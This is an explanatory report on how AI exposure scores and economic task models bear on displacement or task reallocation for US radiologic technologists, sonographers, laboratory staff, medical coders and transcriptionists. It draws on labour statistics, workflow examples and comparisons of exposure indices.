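# AI Exposure of Healthcare Technologists and Medical Records Staff: Displacement or Reallocation of Tasks

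## The occupations and what the question means

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence could do an occupation's tasks or markedly speed them up. Researchers have published exposure scores for hundreds of occupations, and the scores for healthcare jobs vary widely. Medical records staff, who read and classify documents on a screen, tend to score high. Technologists, who carry out scans and laboratory tests, tend to score lower or unevenly because so much of their work involves patients' bodies, machines or blood samples. Because the scores describe tasks, they don't show whether a hospital will employ fewer people, give the same people other duties, or have someone else do the work. The occupations covered in this report held about 956,000 jobs in the United States in 2025.

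### The workers

Radiologic technologists, or radiographers, take X-rays and CT (computed tomography) scans, which combine many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body. MRI technologists run scanners that use magnetic fields, and they inject contrast agents, which help tissues show up on the image. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 278,100 jobs across the two groups in its profile *Radiologic and MRI Technologists*. Technologists do physical work, spending long periods on their feet and lifting or turning patients who need help.

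Sonographers make ultrasound images by moving a handheld probe over the patient's skin. They steer the probe by what they see on the screen, so they judge the image as they acquire it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Diagnostic Medical Sonographers* lists hand–eye coordination among the qualities the job needs. O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. In O*NET OnLine's *Diagnostic Medical Sonographers*, 85% of respondents put their work in the closest category of physical proximity, "near touching," and 40% described the job as not at all automated.

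Clinical laboratory technologists and technicians test blood, urine and tissue. They form the largest group here, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Clinical Laboratory Technologists and Technicians* covers both. Technologists, who typically hold a bachelor's degree, do the more complex and more manual tests and have more responsibility for quality. Technicians run routine tests that may be largely automated. Laboratories were automated well before anyone scored their work for AI exposure. In O*NET OnLine's *Medical and Clinical Laboratory Technicians*, 36% of respondents called the job highly automated and another 42% moderately so, while only 20% reported working near touching distance of other people.

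Medical records specialists compile, check and code patient records. The category includes most medical coders, who translate a clinical record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes for billing and statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Records Specialists*, these specialists give no direct patient care, but they regularly talk with nurses and other staff to clarify a diagnosis or get missing information.

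Medical transcriptionists turn physicians' dictation into written reports. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, speech recognition software now usually prepares a first draft, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects the draft.

| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Typical entry qualification | Largest employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
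| Radiologic technologists and technicians | 234,200 | $80,110 | Associate's degree | Hospitals (60%) |
| MRI technologists | 43,900 | $95,480 | Associate's degree and related experience | Hospitals (61%) |
| Diagnostic medical sonographers | 92,200 | $96,590 | Associate's degree | Hospitals (58%) |
| Clinical laboratory technologists and technicians | 343,000 | $62,930 | Bachelor's degree | Private general hospitals (36%) |
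| Medical records specialists | 200,700 | $51,140 | Postsecondary certificate | Hospitals (28%) |
| Medical transcriptionists | 42,000 | $40,410 | Postsecondary certificate | Physicians' offices (39%) |

Median pay across all US occupations was $50,980. Records specialists earn about that much, transcriptionists earn a good deal less, and sonographers earn nearly twice as much. The two occupations that work almost entirely on screen are also the two lowest paid.

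### One chest X-ray, from order to bill

A physician who suspects pneumonia orders a chest X-ray. The radiologic technologist reads the request, meets the patient, and checks the patient's name and date of birth against the order. The technologist usually also asks a few questions about medical history and explains what is about to happen.

The technologist next positions the patient, which is physical work. For the standard view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector, rolls the shoulders forward so that the shoulder blades clear the lungs, and holds a deep breath. If a patient is too weak, confused or frightened to do this alone, the technologist steadies or moves the patient, or takes a mobile machine to the bedside. O*NET OnLine's *Radiologic Technologists and Technicians* rates each task's importance to the job out of 100, and positioning the patient scores 99, tied with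 positioning the equipment for the highest score. About 78% of respondents reported working near touching distance of others.

The technologist sets the exposure and the distance, moves behind a barrier and triggers the machine. The exposure takes a fraction of a second. The technologist then checks on screen whether the whole of both lungs is in the frame and whether the patient moved. This is screen work, but the patient is still in the room, and if the image is not good enough for diagnosis, the technologist repositions the patient and repeats the exposure. An acceptable image goes into the hospital's digital picture archive.

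The technologist's job is image acquisition, which means producing a usable scan and includes preparing and positioning the patient and operating the machine. The radiologist, a physician who specializes in reading images, handles interpretation by examining the scan on screen for signs of disease. The radiologist may be in another building and in most cases never meets the patient.

An AI system that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray does part of the radiologist's task, but it does not position the patient, which is the technologist's job. Public debate often confuses the two occupations and treats news of such a system as news about "X-ray jobs" in general. The profession's rules separate them. Under the code of ethics that the Kentucky Board of Medical Imaging and Radiation Therapy has posted for radiologic technologists, interpretation and diagnosis fall outside their scope of practice.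 The Wisconsin State Legislature's *Chapter RAD 4* defines radiographers' work as producing images for a licensed practitioner to interpret, or at that practitioner's request.

Sonographers do more interpretation than radiographers. They look for abnormalities while they scan, decide which images to keep and whether to extend the examination, and give the physician a summary of findings, though the physician makes the diagnosis. Software that detects abnormalities in ultrasound images therefore affects part of the sonographer's work, while similar software for X-rays hardly affects the radiographer's.

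The radiologist dictates a report on the chest X-ray. Speech recognition software turns the dictation into text, and either the radiologist or a transcriptionist corrects it. They do all of this work on a screen. O*NET OnLine's *Medical Transcriptionists* lists "Radiology Transcriptionist" among the job titles that workers report and includes imaging studies in the occupation's definition.

A coder then reads the record and assigns one code for the procedure (a chest X-ray with a given number of views) and another for the diagnosis or symptom that justified it. If the order lists a cough but the report lists a fracture, the coder has to ask someone. For a hospital stay, the coder also uses software to assign the patient to a diagnosis-related group, a category that many insurers use to set one payment for the whole stay. Finally, a records specialist or billing clerk enters the charges and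 sends the claim to the insurer. Neither coding nor billing involves the patient, and in principle staff can do both from anywhere with access to the record.

Coding is a smaller part of the records occupation than its reputation suggests. O*NET OnLine's *Medical Records Specialists* lists 17 tasks, and only about four concern codes. The others include scanning paper files, releasing records to people entitled to see them, processing admission and discharge documents, and scheduling appointments. The list has no importance ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the working week goes to coding. O*NET OnLine's *Updates* page dates the tasks to an analyst's work in 2020, before the current generation of AI language tools, and shows no survey of working conditions for the occupation. Some of the database is older still. My Next Move's *Data sources for Medical & Clinical Laboratory Technicians*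 dates the skill and ability ratings for that job to 2014. Many exposure scores start from O*NET's descriptions, so they inherit any gaps or outdated information.

### One blood sample, from draw to result

Like an X-ray, a blood test starts with a physician's order and an identity check. A phlebotomist, who specializes in drawing blood and whose median pay is $45,230, often takes the sample, but a nurse or laboratory technician may also do it. They have to find a vein, insert the needle without contaminating the site, calm patients who dislike needles, and label the tube correctly. This work is physical, and it is the only step in the laboratory's work that involves the patient directly.

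The tube then goes to the laboratory, where staff prepare the blood for testing. Many tests require spinning the blood in a centrifuge to separate the cells from the fluid. This is physical work on objects, and the main hazard is infection. In a large laboratory, machines may do much of this work.

An automated analyzer performs the test and handles many samples at once. The technician loads it, mixes and supplies the chemical reagents, calibrates and cleans it, and finds out what is wrong when it stops. Technicians also run quality control analyses to make sure the machine's results are accurate. People or language models score tasks for exposure using a rubric, which is a fixed list of questions or labels. They have to give a single label to work like this, which involves both reading a number on a screen and opening the machine by hand.

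Someone must then check that the result is accurate, which Virginia VIEW's *Medical and Clinical Laboratory Technologists*, a state career guide, lists among the technologist's core tasks. This is mostly screen work. An implausibly high potassium level may mean that blood cells burst in the tube, in which case the patient needs a new blood draw. If the analyzer flags odd cells, a technologist or technician stains a slide, looks at it under a microscope, and consults a pathologist, the physician who diagnoses disease from specimens, if the cells are abnormal.

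The result then goes into the patient's record. Unlike the X-ray, a routine value usually reaches the ordering physician without a specialist physician interpreting it first, so laboratory staff are the last people to examine it before the ordering physician acts on it. Coding and billing follow much as they did for the X-ray.

### Exposure, displacement and reallocation

Displacement means that an occupation employs fewer people because machines do work they did, whether the fall comes through layoffs, attrition or reduced hiring. Task reallocation means that workers spend the time machines save them on other duties, or that a task passes to another occupation. An occupation with high exposure may see either, or may see no change for years because hospitals don't buy the software.

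Suppose a hospital with twenty coders installs a system that takes over a quarter of their work. At least five things could follow.

- Layoffs: the hospital dismisses five coders.
- Shrinkage by attrition: it dismisses nobody, but leaves posts empty as coders retire or move on, until fifteen remain.
- Fewer entry-level posts: it stops hiring newly certified coders, who used to learn on simple records such as a chest X-ray, and recruits only experienced people for the difficult ones. Total staff may barely change at first, while the way into the occupation narrows.
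- The same staff with changed duties: all twenty stay, and use the freed hours to check the software's codes, question physicians about unclear notes and contest claims that insurers have refused.
- Tasks passing to another occupation or country: physicians approve suggested codes as they sign their notes, or a contractor abroad reviews the records that the software cannot settle.

Layoffs and attrition are displacement, and so is the loss of entry-level posts if it lowers total employment. Changed duties count as reallocation, as do tasks that move elsewhere, because people still do them. But a coder in Ohio whose work has gone to a contractor in another country has still lost a job, and a national employment count would record that loss the same way as one caused by software.

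These outcomes can occur together, and medical transcriptionists have seen at least three of them. They held close to 100,000 wage and salary jobs in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical transcriptionists* (2001). Their duties changed from typing to editing, and some of their work passed to physicians, who can now document a visit in real time with speech recognition. The occupation is also shrinking, though possibly without dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 1,900 fewer jobs over ten years and about 6,200 openings a year from people leaving, so employers could make the whole reduction by leaving about 190 of those openings unfilled each year.

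People who expect displacement start from cost. Coding and transcription turn one kind of text or speech into another, the output is easy to count, and a hospital that needs fewer hours per record has little reason to keep paying for the extra hours. They also argue that fewer technologists can handle the same number of patients if software shortens each scan or a laboratory automates more of its workflow.

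People who expect reallocation see each job as a bundle of tasks. Software that takes over one task leaves the others in place, and in these occupations the remaining tasks include moving a patient in pain, drawing blood, and finding out what a physician meant. They argue that an aging population needs more scans, tests and records, so staff will spend the hours that software frees on work that already needs doing.

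## Economic theory: when automating tasks reduces jobs

In economic models, what happens to workers when a machine takes over some of their tasks depends largely on which tasks are left and how much more of the product people want once it gets cheaper. These models are harder to apply to hospitals, because insurers or governments set many of the prices and physicians decide what to order.

### Tasks that machines take over, and tasks they create

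Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, set out the basic task model. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the procedure well enough to write such rules. They expected computers to replace much of the labor in routine tasks such as record-keeping, and to make workers more productive at medical diagnosis, which is nonroutine. They saw little scope for computers to do either in nonroutine manual work, such as cleaning or driving a truck.

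Their model fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, C is computing power, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine labor in production. Computing power is added to routine labor, so computers and routine workers can replace each other. That sum is multiplied by nonroutine labor, so output requires both routine and nonroutine work. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, pay for routine tasks falls to match the price of computing, and each hour of nonroutine work produces more. US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and the industries that computerized fastest shifted away from it the most.

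The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has since moved. In 2003, the standard examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that AI systems learn from examples, so programmers no longer have to spell out the rules. Medical coders were once protected because no one could program a computer to work out from an untidy note which diagnosis the physician meant. They no longer have that protection, but the other half of the model still holds. When machines do some tasks, the tasks that depend on them can become more valuable.

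In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, as when software assigns the codes for a chest X-ray. This need not shrink the workforce, because automation also has a productivity effect that raises demand for labor. If software shortens each MRI scan, the hospital can offer more appointments, and every appointment needs a technologist. A reinstatement effect also raises demand for labor by creating new tasks that people do better than machines, such as auditing the codes that software assigns or checking that an image-reading system still works after the hospital replaces a scanner.

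These effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks also may not keep paying well. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, a summary of two working papers, reports that new kinds of work carry a wage premium, which fades as more people learn the skills.

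### How much more work would have to come in

Suppose a share s of working time is exposed to AI, and AI saves a fraction r of that time. A case that took one hour then takes 1 − s × r hours. The total hours a hospital needs equal the number of cases multiplied by the hours per case, so the productivity effect keeps total hours, and therefore employment, steady only if it raises the number of cases by a factor of 1/(1 − s × r).

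The figures for s and r in this table are invented for illustration.

| Worker | s | r | Hours per case, if 1 before | Staff needed out of 20, same volume | Rise in volume that keeps all 20 | The same rise per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 17 | 18% | 1.6% |
| Records specialist who codes part of the day | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 14.4 | 39% | 3.3% |
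| Full-time coder | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 170% | 10.5% |

The required growth in volume rises faster than the time saved. The coder's saving per case is about four times the technologist's, but the coder's volume has to grow nearly ten times as much. The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If AI saves half of the coder's exposed time instead of 70%, the required growth drops from 170% to 82%. The middle row matters because coding is only part of the records occupation, and the full-time coder is not typical of it.

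The rule includes only hours and treats r as given, but a realistic r must subtract the work that the software creates. Radiology Today (2026) describes AI tools that flag irrelevant findings or raise false alarms, which a radiologist may then have to explain in the report as errors. New tasks also lower r. If every hour of the old coding work brings six minutes of auditing, the coder's hours per case fall to 0.47 instead of 0.37, and the required growth drops to 113%.

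The hospital may also use the saved time to improve quality. A technologist who finishes the screen work sooner can take longer to calm a frightened patient, in which case hours per case don't fall at all. Managers also can't always turn saved minutes into fewer staff hours. A small hospital with one technologist on the night shift needs that technologist whether a scan takes 20 minutes or 17. The rule also leaves out wages, which can fall while employment stays the same.

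### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck task is one that a person must still do, and it limits how much output can rise when machines do the rest. If AI did all of the technologist's exposed work instantly (r = 1), the other 70% of the job would remain, so each technologist could handle at most 43% more patients. The coder would have only 10% of the job left and could handle up to ten times as many records.

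Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued optimistically in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, responds that people might become far more productive at the last tenth, or there might just be less work and fewer people doing it. For medical coders, the last tenth might consist of asking physicians what they meant. Keeping every coder busy with that would take ten times as many records.

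Bottlenecks also affect quality. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task together, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

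Suppose an MRI scan has three steps: screening the patient for metal, positioning the patient, and checking the images. If the technologist does each step at 90% of the ideal, the scan's quality is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of the ideal. If software then checks the images equally well, and the technologist uses the freed time to raise the other two steps to 95%, the scan's quality rises to 81%. But if the software checks the images at only 60% of the ideal, quality falls to 54%, and the hospital would have done better not to automate that step.

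Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the indices add up the risk to each task separately. They also find that automation can raise workers' income as long as it is partial. Their argument is a real objection to reading exposure scores as forecasts, but it assumes that workers do the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. That is plausible for calming a patient who keeps moving in the scanner, but less so for releasing a record to someone entitled to see it, which a clerk either does correctly or doesn't. Better scans also don't require more technologists unless clinicians order more scans.

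Their model also implies that employers may adopt tools in bundles, because automating one task changes the payoff from automating the next. A coding department could go years with little change and then buy a package that changes most of a coder's job at once. Imas adds in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms have more reason to automate the whole job when it has fewer distinct tasks, because installing AI is expensive and automating a single task may not recover the cost. By this reasoning, a transcriptionist who mainly corrects drafts is more vulnerable than a radiologist, whose job has 26 tasks according to MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*.

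*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer et al., 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and finds that the gains from automation also depend on how the exposed steps are arranged. In a chest X-ray, the technologist positions the patient, checks the image and may then have to reposition the patient. Software can speed up the check, but the technologist still has to be in the room. Transcribing the report, coding it and preparing the claim are consecutive steps done on a computer, so a hospital could automate all three without anyone working between them.

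### Whether the tasks can be split up

Time savings are more likely to lead to job losses when an employer can move a task from one worker to software or another worker. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centers its model on the cost of separating tasks in this way. In a weak bundle, AI performs one task alone and a person does the rest, which makes the job narrower. Workers are then worse off if demand is inelastic enough, meaning that a lower price attracts few extra customers. In a strong bundle, the employer can't separate the tasks, so AI helps the worker without taking over any of them.

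Notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance on a talk about this research list three reasons tasks can stay bundled in one job: the actions need to be synchronized, knowledge from one task helps with another, and an employer can only measure the outcomes jointly. All three apply to sonography. The sonographer moves the probe in response to the image and uses what the patient says to decide where to look, and a poor examination could reflect bad handling or bad judgment. Medical records tasks are easier to separate. A hospital can send coding to software and keep a clerk to release records without doing either task much worse.

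Strong bundles don't always protect workers in related jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that keeping a bundle intact can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, when physicians finish their own notes, their job stays whole and absorbs the medical transcriptionist's work.

Employers can also redesign jobs completely. Gans imagines a radiologist who reads images and consults with other physicians, while a technical worker handles quality assurance. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital might combine consultation and oversight of the AI in one broad role, or split them between two specialists. A study that assumes job descriptions stay the same would miss much of the effect on either worker.

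### Expert tasks and routine tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that whether automation raises or lowers employment in an occupation depends on whether machines take over the more expert or the less expert part of the work. Their main example compares how computers transformed the work of two kinds of US clerk between 1980 and 2018.

Automation took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took some training, such as tracking stock and computing prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Both jobs were exposed to automation, but counting their automatable tasks would not have shown this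 difference in outcomes.

Automation can affect pay and employment by changing how many people are qualified for a job. When machines take over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard tasks has the opposite effect because more people qualify. Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 occupations. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, regardless of how difficult those tasks were, so the effect of losing tasks can either add to or offset the effect of changing who qualifies.

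Automation could raise or lower medical coders' pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. If software codes the simple chest X-rays and leaves the disputed hospital stays to people, coders become fewer and better paid, as accounting clerks did. If software also proposes codes for the difficult records and people just click through them, the job needs less training and pays less. Software that chooses scan settings and judges image quality would take expert tasks away from technologists and leave them with more lifting and positioning of patients, although licensing could still keep untrained people out of the job.

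Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks is that businesses wanted only so much bookkeeping, so more productive clerks left less for others to do. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand is elastic, but they acknowledge it as a plausible alternative. For coders it may be the better explanation, since a hospital has only as many records to code as it has patient visits.

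Newer evidence supports the argument about wages more than the argument about jobs. Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied job postings in 39 countries. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they found slightly higher wages for jobs whose lower-skill tasks AI could do, as Autor and Thompson would expect, in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. But *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of AI exposure measures, reports that in the same study only automation that lowers the expertise a job needs predicted job loss, whereas Autor and Thompson found that such automation increases employment. The difference may come from timing. Employers can cut hiring within months, while less-trained workers may take years to move into an occupation, and Autor and Thompson's data cover almost four decades.

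Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project wages from estimates of individual workers' skills. In their projections, moderate exposure helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, but the effects vary widely within each occupation. Returns to social skills rise while returns to analytical skills fall, which on average favors technologists over medical coders.

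### What governs demand for scans, tests and coded records

Ageing is the most dependable source of growth in demand. The US population over 64 grew by about 140% between 1980 and 2025, or about 2% a year. If the number of scans grew at that rate, it would slightly exceed the 1.6% a year needed to keep the technologists in the table employed. An older population also brings more visits and more records, but growth of 2% a year would fall far short of the 10.5% a year, or about 170% over a decade, needed to keep the full-time coders employed.

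Lower prices protect jobs less than one might expect, because the labor being automated is only part of the cost of a service. Economists measure the response to price as elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity that follows a 1% fall in price. If labor were the only cost of a scan and the hospital passed on the whole saving, an elasticity of one would be enough to keep employment steady. But a scan also requires a machine, a room and a radiologist. If the technologist's time makes up a quarter of the cost, a 15% saving in that time cuts the price by less than 4%. Keeping employment steady would take 18% more scans, and therefore an elasticity above four. The effect is even smaller for coders. If coding makes up 1% of a hospital bill, a 63% saving lowers the bill by about 0.6%, which will not lead patients to visit more often.

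Insurance weakens the link further, since insured patients pay only part of the price and may not notice when it changes. The payment to the provider often matters more. If the payment per scan stays the same while the cost falls, the hospital earns more on each scan and has a reason to offer more. If the insurer cuts the payment to match, that reason disappears. In *Physicians' Financial Incentives*, Clemens and Gottlieb used a change in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, to estimate how payment rates affect the amount of care and the use of advanced technologies. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 regional payment areas into 89, which raised rates in some places and cut them in others for reasons unrelated to local demand.

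Where patients are already waiting for scans, price hardly matters because the demand exists, and technologists can use the time they save to do more scans until the queue clears. This works only if technologists' time is the bottleneck. If the hospital lacks scanners, or radiologists to read the images, patients will still wait for a scanner or for their results.

Cheaper or faster service can also create unplanned uses. An article in the Australian magazine Inside Story applies this idea, the Jevons paradox, to radiology, and cites the move from film to digital images in the early 2000s as a precedent. Use of laboratory tests could grow in the same way, since a physician can order another test on blood already drawn. The effect is smaller in coding. A hospital that could review records cheaply might audit all of them instead of a sample, though software might do most of the auditing.

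### "Exposed, therefore displaced"

AI exposure leads to displacement only if several conditions hold that an exposure score doesn't measure. The hospital must buy the software, and the software must save time even after staff have checked its work. The volume of work must grow too slowly to use up the time saved, and managers must respond by employing fewer people in that occupation instead of changing their duties.

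For technologists, the argument that automation reduces jobs fails if the volume of work grows enough. Demand from an ageing population could offset a 15% saving in labour within a decade, and bottleneck tasks keep the saving from growing very large. But if volume stays flat, a hospital with 20 technologists needs three fewer, so moderate exposure can still reduce jobs.

The premise about volume is strong for full-time coders, because demand for codes follows the number of visits. The best reason to doubt that they will lose jobs is that the software may save less time than assumed. If staff must still read most of the record to check its output, r could be closer to 0.2 than 0.7, and at 0.2 the required growth would fall to 22%. The premise about managers could also fail, because a hospital can move coders into auditing or disputes with insurers, but those jobs would have to absorb more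 than half of the old working time. If r is in fact 0.7, displacement is the more likely outcome.

### "Partly physical, therefore safe"

This inference assumes that machines can't do physical work, but laboratories automated some of it long ago. Following the economist Herbert Simon, Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that machines can often do manual tasks that seem to require human flexibility if the environment is well controlled. Blood tubes come in standard sizes and carry labels, so machines can sort, spin and test them. Drawing the blood is harder to automate because patients vary in size and may be in pain. Physical tasks therefore protect a job only when the surroundings are hard to control.

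It also assumes that the same occupation keeps the physical work. A hospital could have a lower-paid assistant position patients while one technologist operates several scanners from another room. It might then need fewer technologists, even though the physical work would remain. Whether managers can do this depends on the law and on how closely positioning and scanning depend on each other.

Much patient-facing work is talk, though people often treat it as physical work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* describes using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to stay calm on the way to an appointment and to go over the scan results afterward. This is one person's experience, but it shows that explaining and reassuring can be exposed to AI even when moving the patient isn't.

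Finally, pay can fall even when jobs are safe. Inventory clerks kept the physical part of their work and nearly tripled in number, but their hourly pay fell 13%.

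## How exposure scores rate these occupations

Most researchers who score occupations for AI exposure start from O*NET's job descriptions, but they rank the same job differently. Published ranks for radiologic technologists range from the 31st to the 60th percentile of US occupations. The ranks differ partly because raters considered different kinds of AI, and partly because they used different rules for counting tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software.

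### Scores from before ChatGPT

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the best-known early scores in 2013. They labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, which compares seven exposure measures, the nine ratings cover creativity, social skills such as persuasion and caring for others, and physical demands such as finger dexterity and work in awkward positions. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation, and these probabilities averaged 50%.

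This method should give low scores to jobs that need dexterity and care for others, such as radiologic technologist. AI Job Watch, a website that collects job-risk scores, lists radiologic technologists at 23% and medical records specialists at 91%. Each score is the probability that machines could take over the whole job, so 91% doesn't mean that a machine could do 91% of the tasks. Testing such a prediction requires employment figures.

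Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated 18,156 O*NET tasks, rather than whole jobs, on how suitable each was for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. Crowdsourced raters answered 23 questions about each type of work activity, such as whether it takes abstract reasoning or wide-ranging conversation. A need for dexterity or mobility lowers a task's score. The team found that most occupations include some suitable tasks, but that machine learning could fully automate few of them.

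Brynjolfsson often uses radiologists to show why one task shouldn't be treated as a whole job. In an article from MIT, he counts 27 distinct tasks in the job, and reading images is only one of them. Radiologists also counsel patients and coordinate care with other physicians. The warning is fair, but counting tasks can mislead too. Reading images is less than 4% of the list, yet it may take up most of a radiologist's day. Records work has the same problem, since only about a quarter of the occupation's listed tasks involve codes, though a full-time coder does little else.

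*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* found a correlation of 0.986 between machine-learning scores that weight tasks by importance and scores that don't. This suggests that the weights have little effect on the overall ranking of hundreds of occupations, but they could still matter for any one occupation in which a single task fills the day.

The machine-learning scores are also very close together, all between 2.83 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, so small differences in the answers can move an occupation far up or down the ranking. Morticians rank second from the top despite their hands-on work. Dexterity is only one of 23 equally weighted considerations, so the others can outweigh it.

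For his 2020 exposure measure, Michael Webb extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. Inventors can patent a robot or a scientific instrument more easily than a new use for a chatbot, and Webb's scores are high for physical and scientific jobs, with wastewater treatment operators ranked first. A patent on an AI-guided scanner or blood analyzer could therefore raise a technologist's score on this measure without changing it on one that considers only language models.

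For their 2021 index, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked 2,000 people online whether each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, reading comprehension and translation, was related to each of 52 abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score depends on how much it uses the abilities that respondents linked to AI. Singulariki, a website that ranks occupations on several published measures, puts radiologic technologists 0.6 standard deviations below the average, at the 33rd percentile. Because the index is based on abilities, it can't distinguish a technologist who uses eyesight to judge a finished image from one who uses it to notice that a patient is about to fall.

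### Scores built around language models

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published the most widely used exposure rubric. For each O*NET task, raters decide whether a large language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. A task is labeled E0 if it could not, E1 if the model alone would be enough, E2 if the model would need additional software built around it, and E3 if it would need the ability to handle images. Human experts and GPT-4 both rated the tasks.

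The team turned the labels into three scores for each occupation. The score α counts only E1 tasks, β adds tasks that need extra software at half weight, and γ adds them at full weight. The choice of score matters a great deal because GPT-4 put about 41% of tasks in E2 or E3 and only 13.5% in E1.

Singulariki lists a γ of 0.8 for radiologic technologists, at the 60th percentile. Taken at face value, this means the right software could halve the time of about four-fifths of their tasks. That is surprising for people who spend the day moving patients and machines, but the wording of the tasks may explain part of the score. One of the two most important tasks in O*NET OnLine begins "Position imaging equipment and adjust controls to set exposure time." A rater has to give this task a single label, and may label all of it as exposed after picturing software that only chooses the settings.

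The 2025 AI exposure index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, uses the international classification of occupations instead of the American one. Singulariki's *Medical Records and Health Information Technicians* reports that the occupation's six tasks average 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that essentially all are exposed to some degree. The occupation ranks above about 90% of the 427 in the index.

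Two AI companies have measured what people use chatbots for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic matched conversations with Claude, and requests that other software sends to it, to O*NET tasks. A task scores zero unless Claude handled it at least 100 times in the sample and Eloundou's β for the task was at least 0.5. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores where people hand over the work instead of asking for help with it. The average occupation scores 0.08, and the highest scores 0.73. The data don't include a hospital coder's use of software that runs on another company's model.

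Microsoft's researchers matched conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, to broader work activities. They counted an activity only if the AI helped with or performed at least a moderate part of it, and they accounted for how often the AI succeeded. They also had a language model classify tasks as physical or nonphysical and included the result in the final measure. Singulariki gives radiologic technologists a score of 0.1 on this measure, at the 31st percentile.

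On a personal website, Riebel (2026) shows scores for 342 occupations on a scale from 0 to 10. Medical transcriptionists get a 10, and the average US worker gets 4.7. Riebel reserves the top score for jobs that people do almost wholly on a computer and whose tasks current AI can mostly handle. Each score is a language model's overall impression of the occupation and isn't based on ratings of individual tasks, so it is much weaker evidence than the other scores here.

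### Where the scores put these jobs

| Occupation | Measure | Score | Comparison with other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologic technologists | Frey and Osborne | 23% probability of full automation | Average 50% |
| Radiologic technologists | Felten index | −0.6 | 33rd percentile |
| Radiologic technologists | Eloundou, γ | 0.8 | 60th percentile |
| Radiologic technologists | Microsoft | 0.1 | 31st percentile |
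| Medical records staff | Frey and Osborne | 91% probability of full automation | Average 50% |
| Medical records staff | ILO | 0.52 | Above about 90% of 427 occupations |
| Medical transcriptionists | Riebel's scale | 10 out of 10 | Average worker 4.7 |

The scores are in different units, so readers can compare only the positions in the last column. For example, the ILO's score of 0.52 puts records staff near the top of its list, even though it sounds moderate.

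The technologists' ranks vary because the measures differ in which software they count. A γ score includes every task that some future product could speed up, while a score based on Copilot use includes only tasks that users can bring to a chat window, which excludes positioning a patient.

On AI Job Watch, the risks to the two occupations look very different or almost identical depending on the measure. The site lists Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, which are 23% for technologists and 91% for records specialists. It also scores exposure to generative AI, giving technologists 78 out of 100 and records specialists 79. Its comments on technologists also cover AI that reduces the workload of radiologists, a separate occupation.

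*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* plotted the measures against each other across hundreds of occupations. Felten's and Eloundou's scores agree fairly well, probably because both concern what AI could do in principle. Webb's, Brynjolfsson's and Frey and Osborne's scores have little relation to each other or to the newer ones. Frey and Osborne gave the highest probabilities of automation to low-paid jobs, whereas Webb's, Felten's and Eloundou's scores rise with salary.

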